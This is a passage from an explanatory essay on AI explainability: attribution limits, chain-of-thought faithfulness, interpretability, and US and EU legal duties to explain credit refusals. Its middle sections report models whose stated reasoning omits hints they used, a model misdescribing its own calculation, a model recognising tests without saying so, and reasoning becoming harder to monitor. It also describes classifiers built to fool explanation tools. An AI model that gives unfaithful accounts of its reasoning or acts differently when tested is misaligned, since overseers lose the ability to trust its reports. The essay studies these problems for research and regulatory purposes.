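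If a model's only input is income, and its estimate is 0.11 for the applicant and 0.05 on average, any complete method must give income an attribution of 0.06. Two models can both produce these numbers even if, near her income, the estimate falls as income rises in one model and increases in the other. Their averages can still match because they also depend on the estimates for people with very different incomes. The attribution is 0.06 for both models, so she cannot tell from it whether earning more would help her.

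The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a particular case. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a better result than a coin toss. The theorem assumes that the possible models include fairly flexible ones, a condition neural networks easily meet, and that the comparison data include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. It does not apply if the lender knows that its model is linear.

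Because a worst-case guarantee might not reflect how most real models behave, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image-based. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had correctly indicated the direction of the effect, or whether there was any effect at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

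Their remedy is to ask a precise question and run the model repeatedly. The lender can find out whether a higher income would help by entering 100 different incomes and looking at the estimates. Checking many inputs together takes more runs. In one of their examples, detecting whether ten inputs affect the output takes about 20,000, which is still feasible for many models.

The theorem limits what people can learn from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later papers misreport it, including *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), which describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives further evidence that attributions can mislead, with examples in which SHAP assigns 0 to the only relevant input, and proposes logical definitions of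 relevance instead.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved a different limit in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. An explanation provides recourse if following it leads to a sufficiently better outcome. They call an explanation robust if a small change in the case never makes the explanation change abruptly.

Suppose a lender only approves loans of up to 20 months or at least 40 months, and an applicant can change the length of her loan by up to 15 months. The explanation is a number whose sign shows whether she should lengthen or shorten the loan.

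1. At 22 months she can reach 20 but not 40, so the number must be negative, for a shorter loan.
2. At 38 months she can reach 40 but not 20, so it must be positive, for a longer loan.
3. If the number never jumps, it must pass through zero somewhere between them.
4. It cannot be zero below 25 months, where only a shorter loan works, or above 35 months, where only a longer one does.
5. Between 25 and 35 months both options work, but zero recommends neither.

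Therefore, no single number can provide recourse for every applicant without changing abruptly at some point. Fokkema and colleagues prove that models with this limit exist for a very wide range of goals, and that the limit also covers counterfactuals. The limit does not apply to models whose approved cases form a region without dents or gaps, such as linear models, because the nearest approved case is then always unique and moves smoothly as the applicant's details change.

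Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first and suggest giving people several options instead of one. The applicant with a 30-month loan would then learn that either 20 or 40 months would work. A rule requiring "robust" explanations could penalise a lender for jumps in its explanations that it cannot avoid while giving useful advice.

Caraker and colleagues consider what happens when a lender retrains its model. They call a ranking of the model's inputs faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it puts every input in order. Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense. When inputs are closely correlated, models that predict equally well can rank them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking then changes from one model to the next, while a stable one misrepresents at least one of them. Caraker and colleagues prove that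 a ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves those inputs tied, which makes it incomplete. They verified the proof by computer.

In one survey of 77 public data sets, attributions were unstable in 68%. The survey suggests that income and the debt-to-income ratio could swap places as the top factor in about half of credit models retrained with only a different random starting point. If a lender bases the reasons it gives refused applicants on such a ranking, those reasons could also change with the random starting point.

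They propose averaging the attributions from at least 25 models, and report that this reduces reversals to below 1%. But the lender normally uses only one of those models to refuse the applicant, and the average may not describe that model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead supports attributions to groups of inputs. In the two-input example, the pair gets 0.5 in both versions, so reporting the pair as a group removes the disagreement, but it also hides that the model uses only one of the two inputs.

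### Whether stated reasoning reflects the real cause

Language models can write out intermediate steps before an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The steps often improve the answer and look like an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that people need further evidence before treating them as one. They set four conditions for faithful reasoning:

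- each step affects the answer
- the answer depends on the steps
- the steps include every important cause
- the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

The last condition fits poorly, because an accurate account of a faulty calculation would itself be faulty. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say the condition isn't a strict requirement. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) leaves it out. Its criteria are whether the reasoning determines the answer, whether it captures all the relevant information from the question, and whether altering the reasoning changes the answer.

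Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that suggests an answer. Suppose the model switches to the suggested answer in 200 cases and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them. The reasoning then disclosed an important cause of the switch only 25% of the time. Barez and colleagues report disclosure rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. They also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For instance, reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other steps that influenced the answer.

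Looking inside a model can give more direct evidence. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was correct, but this plausible explanation left out part of the calculation.

A model's stated reasoning sometimes contributes to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task, and another in which models kept writing long after the answer was fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and finds that their effect on what follows depends on the difficulty of the task. Results on easy questions may therefore be weak evidence of how a model uses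 its reasoning on hard ones.

A correct answer is not good evidence of faithful reasoning, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between the two. However, unfaithfulness at the final step rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. Reviewers might therefore use uncertainty to decide which explanations to check first.

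Newer models may make the problem worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More capable models will probably need written reasoning for fewer tasks. If written reasoning is most faithful when a model needs it, people will then be able to rely on it in fewer cases.

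Many researchers still rely on chain of thought as an account of a model's real reasoning. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and found that 21.7% relied on it in this way to support their main method or a safety claim. A language model classified the papers from excerpts, so the exact share is uncertain. Researchers could improve matters by training models directly for faithfulness, and *Position* (2026) points out that existing measures could serve as training goals. They would then need a different measure to check the result, because a model can improve on the measure it was trained on without becoming more faithful in general.

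### What mechanistic interpretability can establish

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a neural network. Researchers identify internal components that seem to affect the output, change or remove them, and check whether the output changes as expected. A successful experiment shows that a component affected the output in the cases tested, which is stronger evidence than a plausible description.

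Confirming one mechanism behind a model's behaviour doesn't show that researchers have found everything that matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that other mechanisms may contribute to the same behaviour. Most current methods for tracing a model's calculations explain how it produces one token, a word or part of a word, and work poorly on behaviour that unfolds over a long text. Confirming a mechanism also does not guarantee that developers can control the behaviour. The review describes these as open problems, not permanent barriers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise says that the central question is whether methods that work on narrow behaviours and smaller systems will work on the most advanced models.

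Two leading teams have narrowed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Smith and seven co-authors announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where researchers now concentrate on monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

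*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one explainability tool. A language model represents information internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. One part of the tool turns these into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some tests as tests without mentioning this in its output.

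Such findings are directly relevant to models that behave differently when tested. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and text that helps reconstruct the numbers could still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Signs of test recognition found this way are useful evidence, but their absence does not show that the model failed to recognize the test.

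Researchers have also become more hopeful about neurons, the individual units of a network. Many had thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts and that separating them would require training a second model. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this view rested on a misreading of early evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He presents his broader view as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports it with evidence that people can describe neurons in language models concisely and predict when they will respond. Even a clear description of each neuron would not explain how neurons combine to produce a decision.

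The practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of these seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who tested only the model's answers could wrongly conclude that it was gone.

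## Explanation as a legal and supervisory duty

Researchers judge an explanation mainly by whether it matches what the model computed. Legislators also want it to be useful to the person who receives it. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may need to correct a mistake, challenge the decision or apply again with a better chance. Bank supervisors are more concerned with the bank's staff, who have to understand a model well enough to control it. An explanation that helps applicants can be useless to staff, and vice versa.

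### The reasons a US lender must give

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a US lender that refuses a consumer credit must send her an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that her credit score was too low or that she did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. Congress added the duty in 1976. A Senate committee expected it to discourage discrimination, teach people where their credit fell short, and let them correct wrong information that a lender had relied on.

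The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help.

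However, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess the meaning there, but some factors are harder to interpret. For example, a lender might approve only loans of up to 20 months or at least 40. If it refuses someone who asked for 30 months, a notice that lists "length of loan" satisfies her right to reasons under US law. That right doesn't extend to recourse, so the notice need not tell her whether to ask for a longer or shorter loan.

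Wrong data can also go unnoticed. Suppose a faulty data feed lists an applicant's annual income as $4,000 when she earns $48,000. If the bank gives "income" as its reason for rejecting her, the reason is accurate, and she will probably conclude that she earns too little. A new Colorado law may help in such cases. From 1 January 2027, it will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant who saw the $4,000 figure would recognise the mistake.

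The source of the reasons depends on how the lender reached the decision to refuse the applicant. If the invented lender refuses her automatically under its fixed rule on repayments above 45% of income, it must name that factor in the notice. If it refuses her on the model's estimate alone, the reasons must come from the inputs the model scored. In borderline cases, where the estimate doesn't decide the outcome and a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's assessment. The lender therefore has to record what its officers considered, because analysing the model can't reveal it.

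A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires lenders to disclose certain credit scores they use and the key factors that lowered them. Under the CFPB commentary, disclosing these factors does not replace giving the reasons for the refusal. For example, late payments may have lowered an applicant's credit bureau score, while the lender refused the loan because the applicant had just changed jobs.

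### Choosing the principal reasons

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons, but the commentary accepts two for scoring systems. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable.

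Suppose a scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 100, and an applicant scores 80.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 55 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 40 | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 16 | None | 28 | 3 |

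If the lender gives two reasons, the first method yields missed payments and length of residence, and the second yields income and missed payments. Both notices would be lawful. The principal reasons therefore depend partly on the comparison group, even for a scorecard simple enough to work out by hand.

Attribution methods depend on the same choice of comparison group. Because a scorecard adds up points, an applicant's shortfalls from the average of all applicants equal the SHAP attributions that treat the inputs as independent, with the sign reversed. Comparing the applicant with those who just passed gives the other set of shortfalls. Lenders that use SHAP in this way are extending a method the CFPB already accepts.

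The extension is less secure for a complex model. A neural network doesn't award separate points for income and debts, so there may be no factor scores to compare with an average. The effect of an irregular income might also depend on the applicant's debts, and the attribution method would then have to divide the joint effect between them. The lender could argue that the results are substantially similar to those of an accepted method, but the commentary does not explain how to compare them when the accepted methods cannot be applied directly.

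### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars, which set out its reading of the law for other enforcement agencies, on how these duties apply to complex models. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), addressed lenders whose algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB said these lenders must still give specific reasons and cannot use the complexity of their own technology as an excuse. A footnote added that, because post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these explanations, which the CFPB thought might not be possible for less interpretable models.

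The second, Circular 2023-03, concerned the CFPB's sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on the list if it did not describe the actual one. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. The CFPB also wanted more detail where a lender relied on unusual data. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to write more than "purchasing history".

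Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the CFPB's general reasoning was that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and reinstated only if it was needed to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the CFPB now accepts opacity as an excuse.

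Most of what the circulars required follows from rules that remain. The statute requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate. Under the instructions for the sample forms, in an appendix to Regulation B, ticking the closest factor is insufficient if the lender used a different one. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still had these instructions in August 2026. In their example, a lender that treats bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should disclose them separately, either by adding to the form or by ticking "other" and explaining.

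The withdrawal probably matters more for how much detail lenders must give. The same instructions repeat that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender could rely on this to defend giving "purchasing history" as a reason, and the customer could reply that the phrase is too broad to be specific. Without the second circular, the customer has one less document to cite, although NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation.

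Regulation B changed in 2026, but not on this point. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists the three subjects of the rule issued on 22 April: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB removed the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office.

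The change may still make the notices less useful. Several refused applicants might compare their letters, find that all of them list length of residence, and suspect that this factor mostly excludes recent immigrants. Under the CFPB's current reading, that effect alone no longer supports a claim under the federal credit law, though they may have a claim under state law. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the law firm Steptoe expects legal risk to shift towards state enforcement and private lawsuits. It mentions a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender over AI models that could have led to disparate harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

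A second rule, issued on 1 May, dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans. Business owners can still get the reasons they were denied, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether lenders give different reasons to different groups.

### The right to an explanation under EU data protection law

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her. Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the dispute over what that phrase means reached the Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

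The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this duty, because she could not understand either. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

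The GDPR lets people contest these decisions and express their point of view, and the Court reasoned that they can hardly do so without knowing how a company used their data. It rejected the full formula as an explanation because the customer could not use it, though a researcher might regard the formula as the most faithful explanation possible, since it is the model itself. A simple explanation that misdescribes the calculation would also fail, because the company must explain what it actually applied.

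Suppose the lender's Irish business refuses an applicant whose estimated probability of default is 0.11. A letter listing "income" and "missed payments" might satisfy Regulation B, but it probably falls short of the Court's standard because she could not tell from it how the lender used those facts. The lender could add a counterfactual, for example that she would have got the loan if her income had been €4,000 higher.

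Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrecy. The Court held that a company cannot withhold information just by declaring it secret. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that an Austrian provision was incompatible with EU law because it generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret.

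The right applies mainly to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. At the invented lender, a refusal that follows automatically from the 0.08 cut-off clearly qualifies. A decision probably doesn't qualify if a loan officer reconsiders a borderline application and could easily decide either way.

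### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act can help applicants in those borderline cases. Under Article 86, the organisation using a system, which the Act calls the deployer, owes an explanation to people affected by its decisions. Article 13 separately covers the information the deployer itself needs.

| | Article 13 | Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must provide it? | The provider | The deployer | The organisation responsible for the data processing |
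| Who receives it? | The deployer | A person affected by the decision | The person whose data it processed |
| What must it contain? | Enough to interpret the output and use the system properly | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Does it cover a decision in which a loan officer had real influence? | Yes | Yes, if based on the output of a listed high-risk system | Generally not |

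Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR takes precedence for fully automated refusals. The affected person must also consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation it requires concerns the whole decision. If an estimate of 0.079 made a case borderline and the officer then refused the loan because of an unexplained gap in the applicant's employment, explaining only the estimate would omit the reason for the refusal.

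A provider could meet Article 13 and still leave the deployer unable to meet Article 86. For example, a vendor might sell the lender a scoring system with instructions that describe its accuracy, its known weaknesses and how to use an estimate such as 0.11 correctly. Loan officers could interpret the output and know when to distrust it. But if the system returns only a number, they may not know which facts about an applicant raised it. The lender would then have trouble explaining the main elements of a refusal based on the score. The lender would benefit from a contract that requires the vendor to supply this information, since the applicant's claim under Article 86 is against the lender, not the vendor.

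Researchers have disagreed about whether the Act requires explainability techniques. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal*, argued that the draft Act set minimum requirements of explainability for high-risk systems, and examined how to measure whether technical explanations met them. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, argued that the draft neither required such techniques nor banned black boxes, and that providers could achieve transparency by other means, including good documentation and human oversight. They also doubted that the techniques were mature enough for the law to require them.

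The final text fits the second reading better. Article 13 requires instructions to cover a system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14, on human oversight, mentions interpretation tools and methods as an example of what can help people understand an output. Neither article names a technique such as SHAP. But providers must still make their systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and for some complex models that may be impractical without an explanation tool. The Act therefore probably requires explainability techniques for some products, but not in general.

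The start date of Article 86 is also unclear for credit systems. The article is in a different chapter from the duties that legislators postponed, so an applicant might argue that it already applies. But it depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, and a lender could reply that this classification has no effect for credit systems until December 2027. The transitional clause for older systems may also exclude a model already in use by then. The GDPR already covers fully automated refusals, whatever the timing of Article 86.

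### What bank supervisors want from explainability

Supervisors have seldom defined explainability as a separate duty. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, found that most existing guidance on model risk covers it only implicitly. A bank that has to document how a model works and let reviewers challenge it needs some way to understand the model, even if the guidance never mentions explainability.

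The paper acknowledges that popular explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable. It suggests that supervisors could still accept less explainability where a model performs better, provided that the bank manages the added risk through measures such as monitoring, data controls and human oversight. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain types of exposure or set a minimum for the resulting capital requirement. These safeguards can limit a bank's losses, but a refused applicant would not learn from them why she was refused.

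In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies suggest "interpretability measures" as a more practical alternative to theory for some models, but they don't define the term. A bank could present a model with few inputs, a chart of how a model's output changes with income, or a ranking of inputs by average attribution. Each might help reviewers spot a different fault.

Suppose reviewers average the attributions over 100,000 applications and are satisfied to find that income and debts matter most, as experienced bankers would expect. The lender then prints those two reasons in every refusal letter. One applicant has a high income and no debts, but the model refused her because of four missed payments, so her letter is false. The ranking may still have been adequate for the reviewers, since it described the model's behaviour on average.

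A bank can also send good refusal letters without understanding its model. Suppose the bank gives every refused applicant accurate reasons and a correct counterfactual, but the model still treats a blank missed-payments field as zero and so approves risky borrowers in Ireland. Those borrowers receive no refusal letters, and the fault does not appear in any of the explanations. To find it, a reviewer would have to examine approvals as well, or submit a test application with the field blank and see what the model does.

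The OCC framework of November 2026 treats explainability as a matter of risk. Morrison Foerster lists it among the factors a bank may consider when classifying a use of AI, along with others such as how easily the bank can reverse a decision and how much autonomy the system has. According to the framework, complexity and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law. The framework does not change banks' existing legal duties.

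Those duties matter if the lender uses a language model to draft its refusal letters. Given only an application form and the fact of the refusal, the language model may write that the applicant's debts are too high. The reason is clear and plausible, so an officer may see nothing wrong, but the letter breaches Regulation B if the default model relied mainly on missed payments. The lender has to derive the reasons from the default model first and use the language model only to phrase them.

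Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework for failing to address the risk that AI rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). US law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, so guaranteeing an explanation would add little unless it had to be fuller. Audits would add more, since applicants cannot tell from a refusal letter whether the reasons are accurate. The framework may still influence how banks prepare their explanations. It isn't binding, but banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI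 guidance for examiners* (2026).

### Whether attribution methods meet these duties

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess and their colleague P-R Stark to test explanation tools on lending models. Their *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) covered tools from seven technology companies and open-source methods. The models ranged from logistic regression, a traditional statistical formula, to neural networks. The researchers examined whether the tools identified inputs that affected a model's predictions, whether different tools agreed, and whether the results would help a lender meet its legal duties.

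Some tools identified important inputs reliably, even in complex models, but no tool did best on every test. Results also depended heavily on how the lender chose and used its tool. The study is good evidence that lenders can sometimes get useful reasons from a complex model. It gives less assurance about any particular refusal letter, because a tool that does well on average can be wrong about one applicant. If a lender refuses 20,000 people a year and its tool picks the right reasons for 95% of them, the other 1,000 receive a false or incomplete explanation.

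The choice between versions of SHAP can determine whether a notice is lawful. Suppose a model uses an applicant's total debts but not her number of credit cards, which is closely correlated with them. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between inputs can still attribute part of the refusal to the cards. The US commentary allows a notice to list only factors "actually scored", so listing the number of cards would be inaccurate. The version that treats inputs as independent therefore suits the notice better.

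Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution may not reveal whether a higher income would help an applicant. This limit is less of a problem in the US than in the EU, because a US lender may lawfully list "income" without knowing this. An Irish applicant has to understand how the lender used her income, so the lender would have to run the model with different incomes. That would be worth doing for American applicants too, but the commentary does not require it.

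### When the explainer and the recipient are opponents

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that better explanation methods will not solve the problem, because the person who chooses the explanation often has reasons to mislead the person who receives it. Applied to the lender, their argument runs roughly as follows:

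1. The law requires explanations so that people can check and contest decisions.
2. A lender that has refused an applicant wants to avoid a challenge, while she may want to bring one. Their interests conflict.
3. A complex model's decision has many possible post-hoc explanations, depending on the method, its settings and the comparison data. No accepted standard picks out the correct one.
4. The lender makes these choices, so it can select an explanation that suits it.
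5. The applicant sees only the result and cannot tell whether the lender selected it for that purpose.
6. An examiner with full access to the model and data could test the explanation, but could also investigate the decision directly and would not need it.
7. Post-hoc explanations therefore fail to achieve the law's purpose where interests conflict.

The third and fourth steps are possible even with a simple model like the scorecard in the table. A lender worried that "length of residence" will attract complaints from recent immigrants can compare applicants with the average of all applicants instead of the average of those who narrowly passed. The two reasons in its letter then become income and missed payments. Nothing in the letter is false, and the CFPB accepts this method.

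Lenders could also build a model to deceive the explanation tool. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that applied a discriminatory rule to real people but a harmless one to the artificial cases these methods rely on. In one test, race alone determined the decisions on real cases, and the explanations largely hid this. The experiment doesn't show that any lender does this. Such deception would be harder than choosing a convenient explanation method, would leave more evidence, and would be difficult to pass off as an honest mistake.

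One could reply that the second step of Bordt and colleagues' argument is too general. Lenders earn money from people who repay, so a lender often gains if a refused applicant learns to reduce her debts and comes back. Both also want to correct a faulty income figure. Their interests diverge most when the true reason for a refusal might be unlawful or embarrassing. The argument is therefore much stronger against using explanations as evidence that a lender did not discriminate than against using them as advice.

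Regulators could also remove some of the lender's freedom by fixing the method in advance. If the CFPB accepted only the comparison with people who just passed, the lender in the example would have to disclose length of residence. The lender could still influence the result through its choice of inputs, for instance by splitting length of residence into several narrower facts that each matter less. Interpretable models would reduce the ambiguity further but, as the two sets of shortfalls show, would not remove it. A lender with a simple scorecard could show the applicant her points for every factor and let her judge which were the principal reasons.

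Counterfactuals avoid part of the problem because an examiner with access to the model can test them, but the lender can still choose which one to disclose. The lender might tell an applicant that the model would have approved her with a higher income, but not that it would also have approved her at a different address, so she would not learn that her address mattered.

The sixth step overlooks a difference between the examiner and the applicant. An examiner may not need the explanation, but cannot investigate every refusal, and the applicant needs something to work with in the meantime. The examiner could take a random sample of letters, test the reasons against the model and penalise the lender for misleading ones. If 5% of letters were misleading, a random sample of 100 would include at least one with a probability of

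1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The lender would then have a reason to be honest in all its letters, including the ones nobody checks. This depends on examiners having access to the model and a standard for what counts as misleading. The Court of Justice has partly addressed access by letting authorities see disputed trade secrets. The standard is harder, because an examiner who found the convenient choice of comparison group in the scorecard example would have no ground in Regulation B for objecting to it.

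## Do mismatched words cause paper compliance?

Paper compliance means satisfying the wording or paperwork of a requirement without having the property that its authors wanted. The invented lender would achieve it if an authority wanted protection against a recession and accepted a robustness report about typing errors. One explanation blames differences in vocabulary. The argument has four premises:

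1. A requirement uses a word such as "robust" without fixing the conditions a system must withstand.
2. The people who implement the requirement supply the meaning that is usual in their own profession.
3. A system can satisfy that meaning while the intended protection is absent.
4. Whoever checks the system accepts the result.

Each premise needs its own evidence, and even good evidence that each one is often true would not show that they are often true together. Suppose a regulator issues 100 requirements, and 60 contain an undefined word. Implementers supply a different meaning in half of those, which leaves 30. The protection is missing in 40% of the 30, or 12 cases, and checkers accept three quarters of the 12, so nine of the original 100 requirements result in paper compliance.

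If the regulator had defined its words well enough that only 20 requirements were vague, there would have been three cases instead of nine. There would also have been three if it had kept the vague words but trained its checkers to accept only a quarter of the defective cases. Either change would have prevented most of the failures, so a case of paper compliance does not show whether the wording or the checking was at fault.

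### How well each premise is supported

Some important requirements contain undefined words. The AI Act leaves "robustness" and "validation procedures" undefined, and SR 26-2 does not define "interpretability measures". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) makes a similar complaint about "audit", which appears in both American and European law. Other rules are much more exact, such as Regulation B's four conditions for credit scoring systems.

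When a requirement leaves a term undefined, implementers plausibly fall back on their own profession's meaning, but the evidence is indirect. FDA warned device makers about confusion over "validation", but the warning doesn't show how many submissions went wrong because of it. Nobody seems to have given engineers, bank reviewers and lawyers the same undefined requirement and compared what they did with it. A firm's staff may also understand what the legislators wanted and deliberately choose an easier meaning because it is cheaper, and the finished documents would look the same as if they had misunderstood.

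A system can satisfy one meaning of a term without providing the intended protection. The invented lender's data scientists, for example, validated a model that failed Irish borrowers. Epic's first sepsis model likewise did well under the company's definition of sepsis and missed two thirds of cases under Michigan's. Epic, however, was supplying hospitals with a product, and no legal requirement depended on the definition. How often this happens with legal requirements is unknown.

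The evidence on whether checkers accept mismatched words is mixed. EU law makes acceptance partly automatic, because systems that follow a cited standard get a presumption of conformity. Much then depends on the European Commission's review before a standard is cited. The Commission has already caught one mismatch at that stage, and told the European Ombudsman that it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

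The Commission's checklist for that review includes whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce its tests. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard even after its citation. These safeguards count against the premise that checkers accept whatever they receive. But officials studying a handful of standards have an easier job than a national authority that must later judge many products.

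No published study appears to have followed an AI requirement through all four steps, from an undefined word to a checker accepting the wrong property. The closest research on that last step comes from employment law.

### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that law takes part of its meaning from the organisations it regulates, a process she called legal endogeneity. It begins with an ambiguous law, such as a ban on discrimination that does not specify what an employer must do. Employers respond by creating visible structures, such as an equal opportunity office, an anti-harassment policy or a grievance procedure. As these spread, people come to regard them as compliance. Employment lawyers assure their clients that such structures will protect them, and later make the same argument in court. Judges eventually treat having a structure as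 a sign that the employer obeyed the law, without asking whether the structure works.

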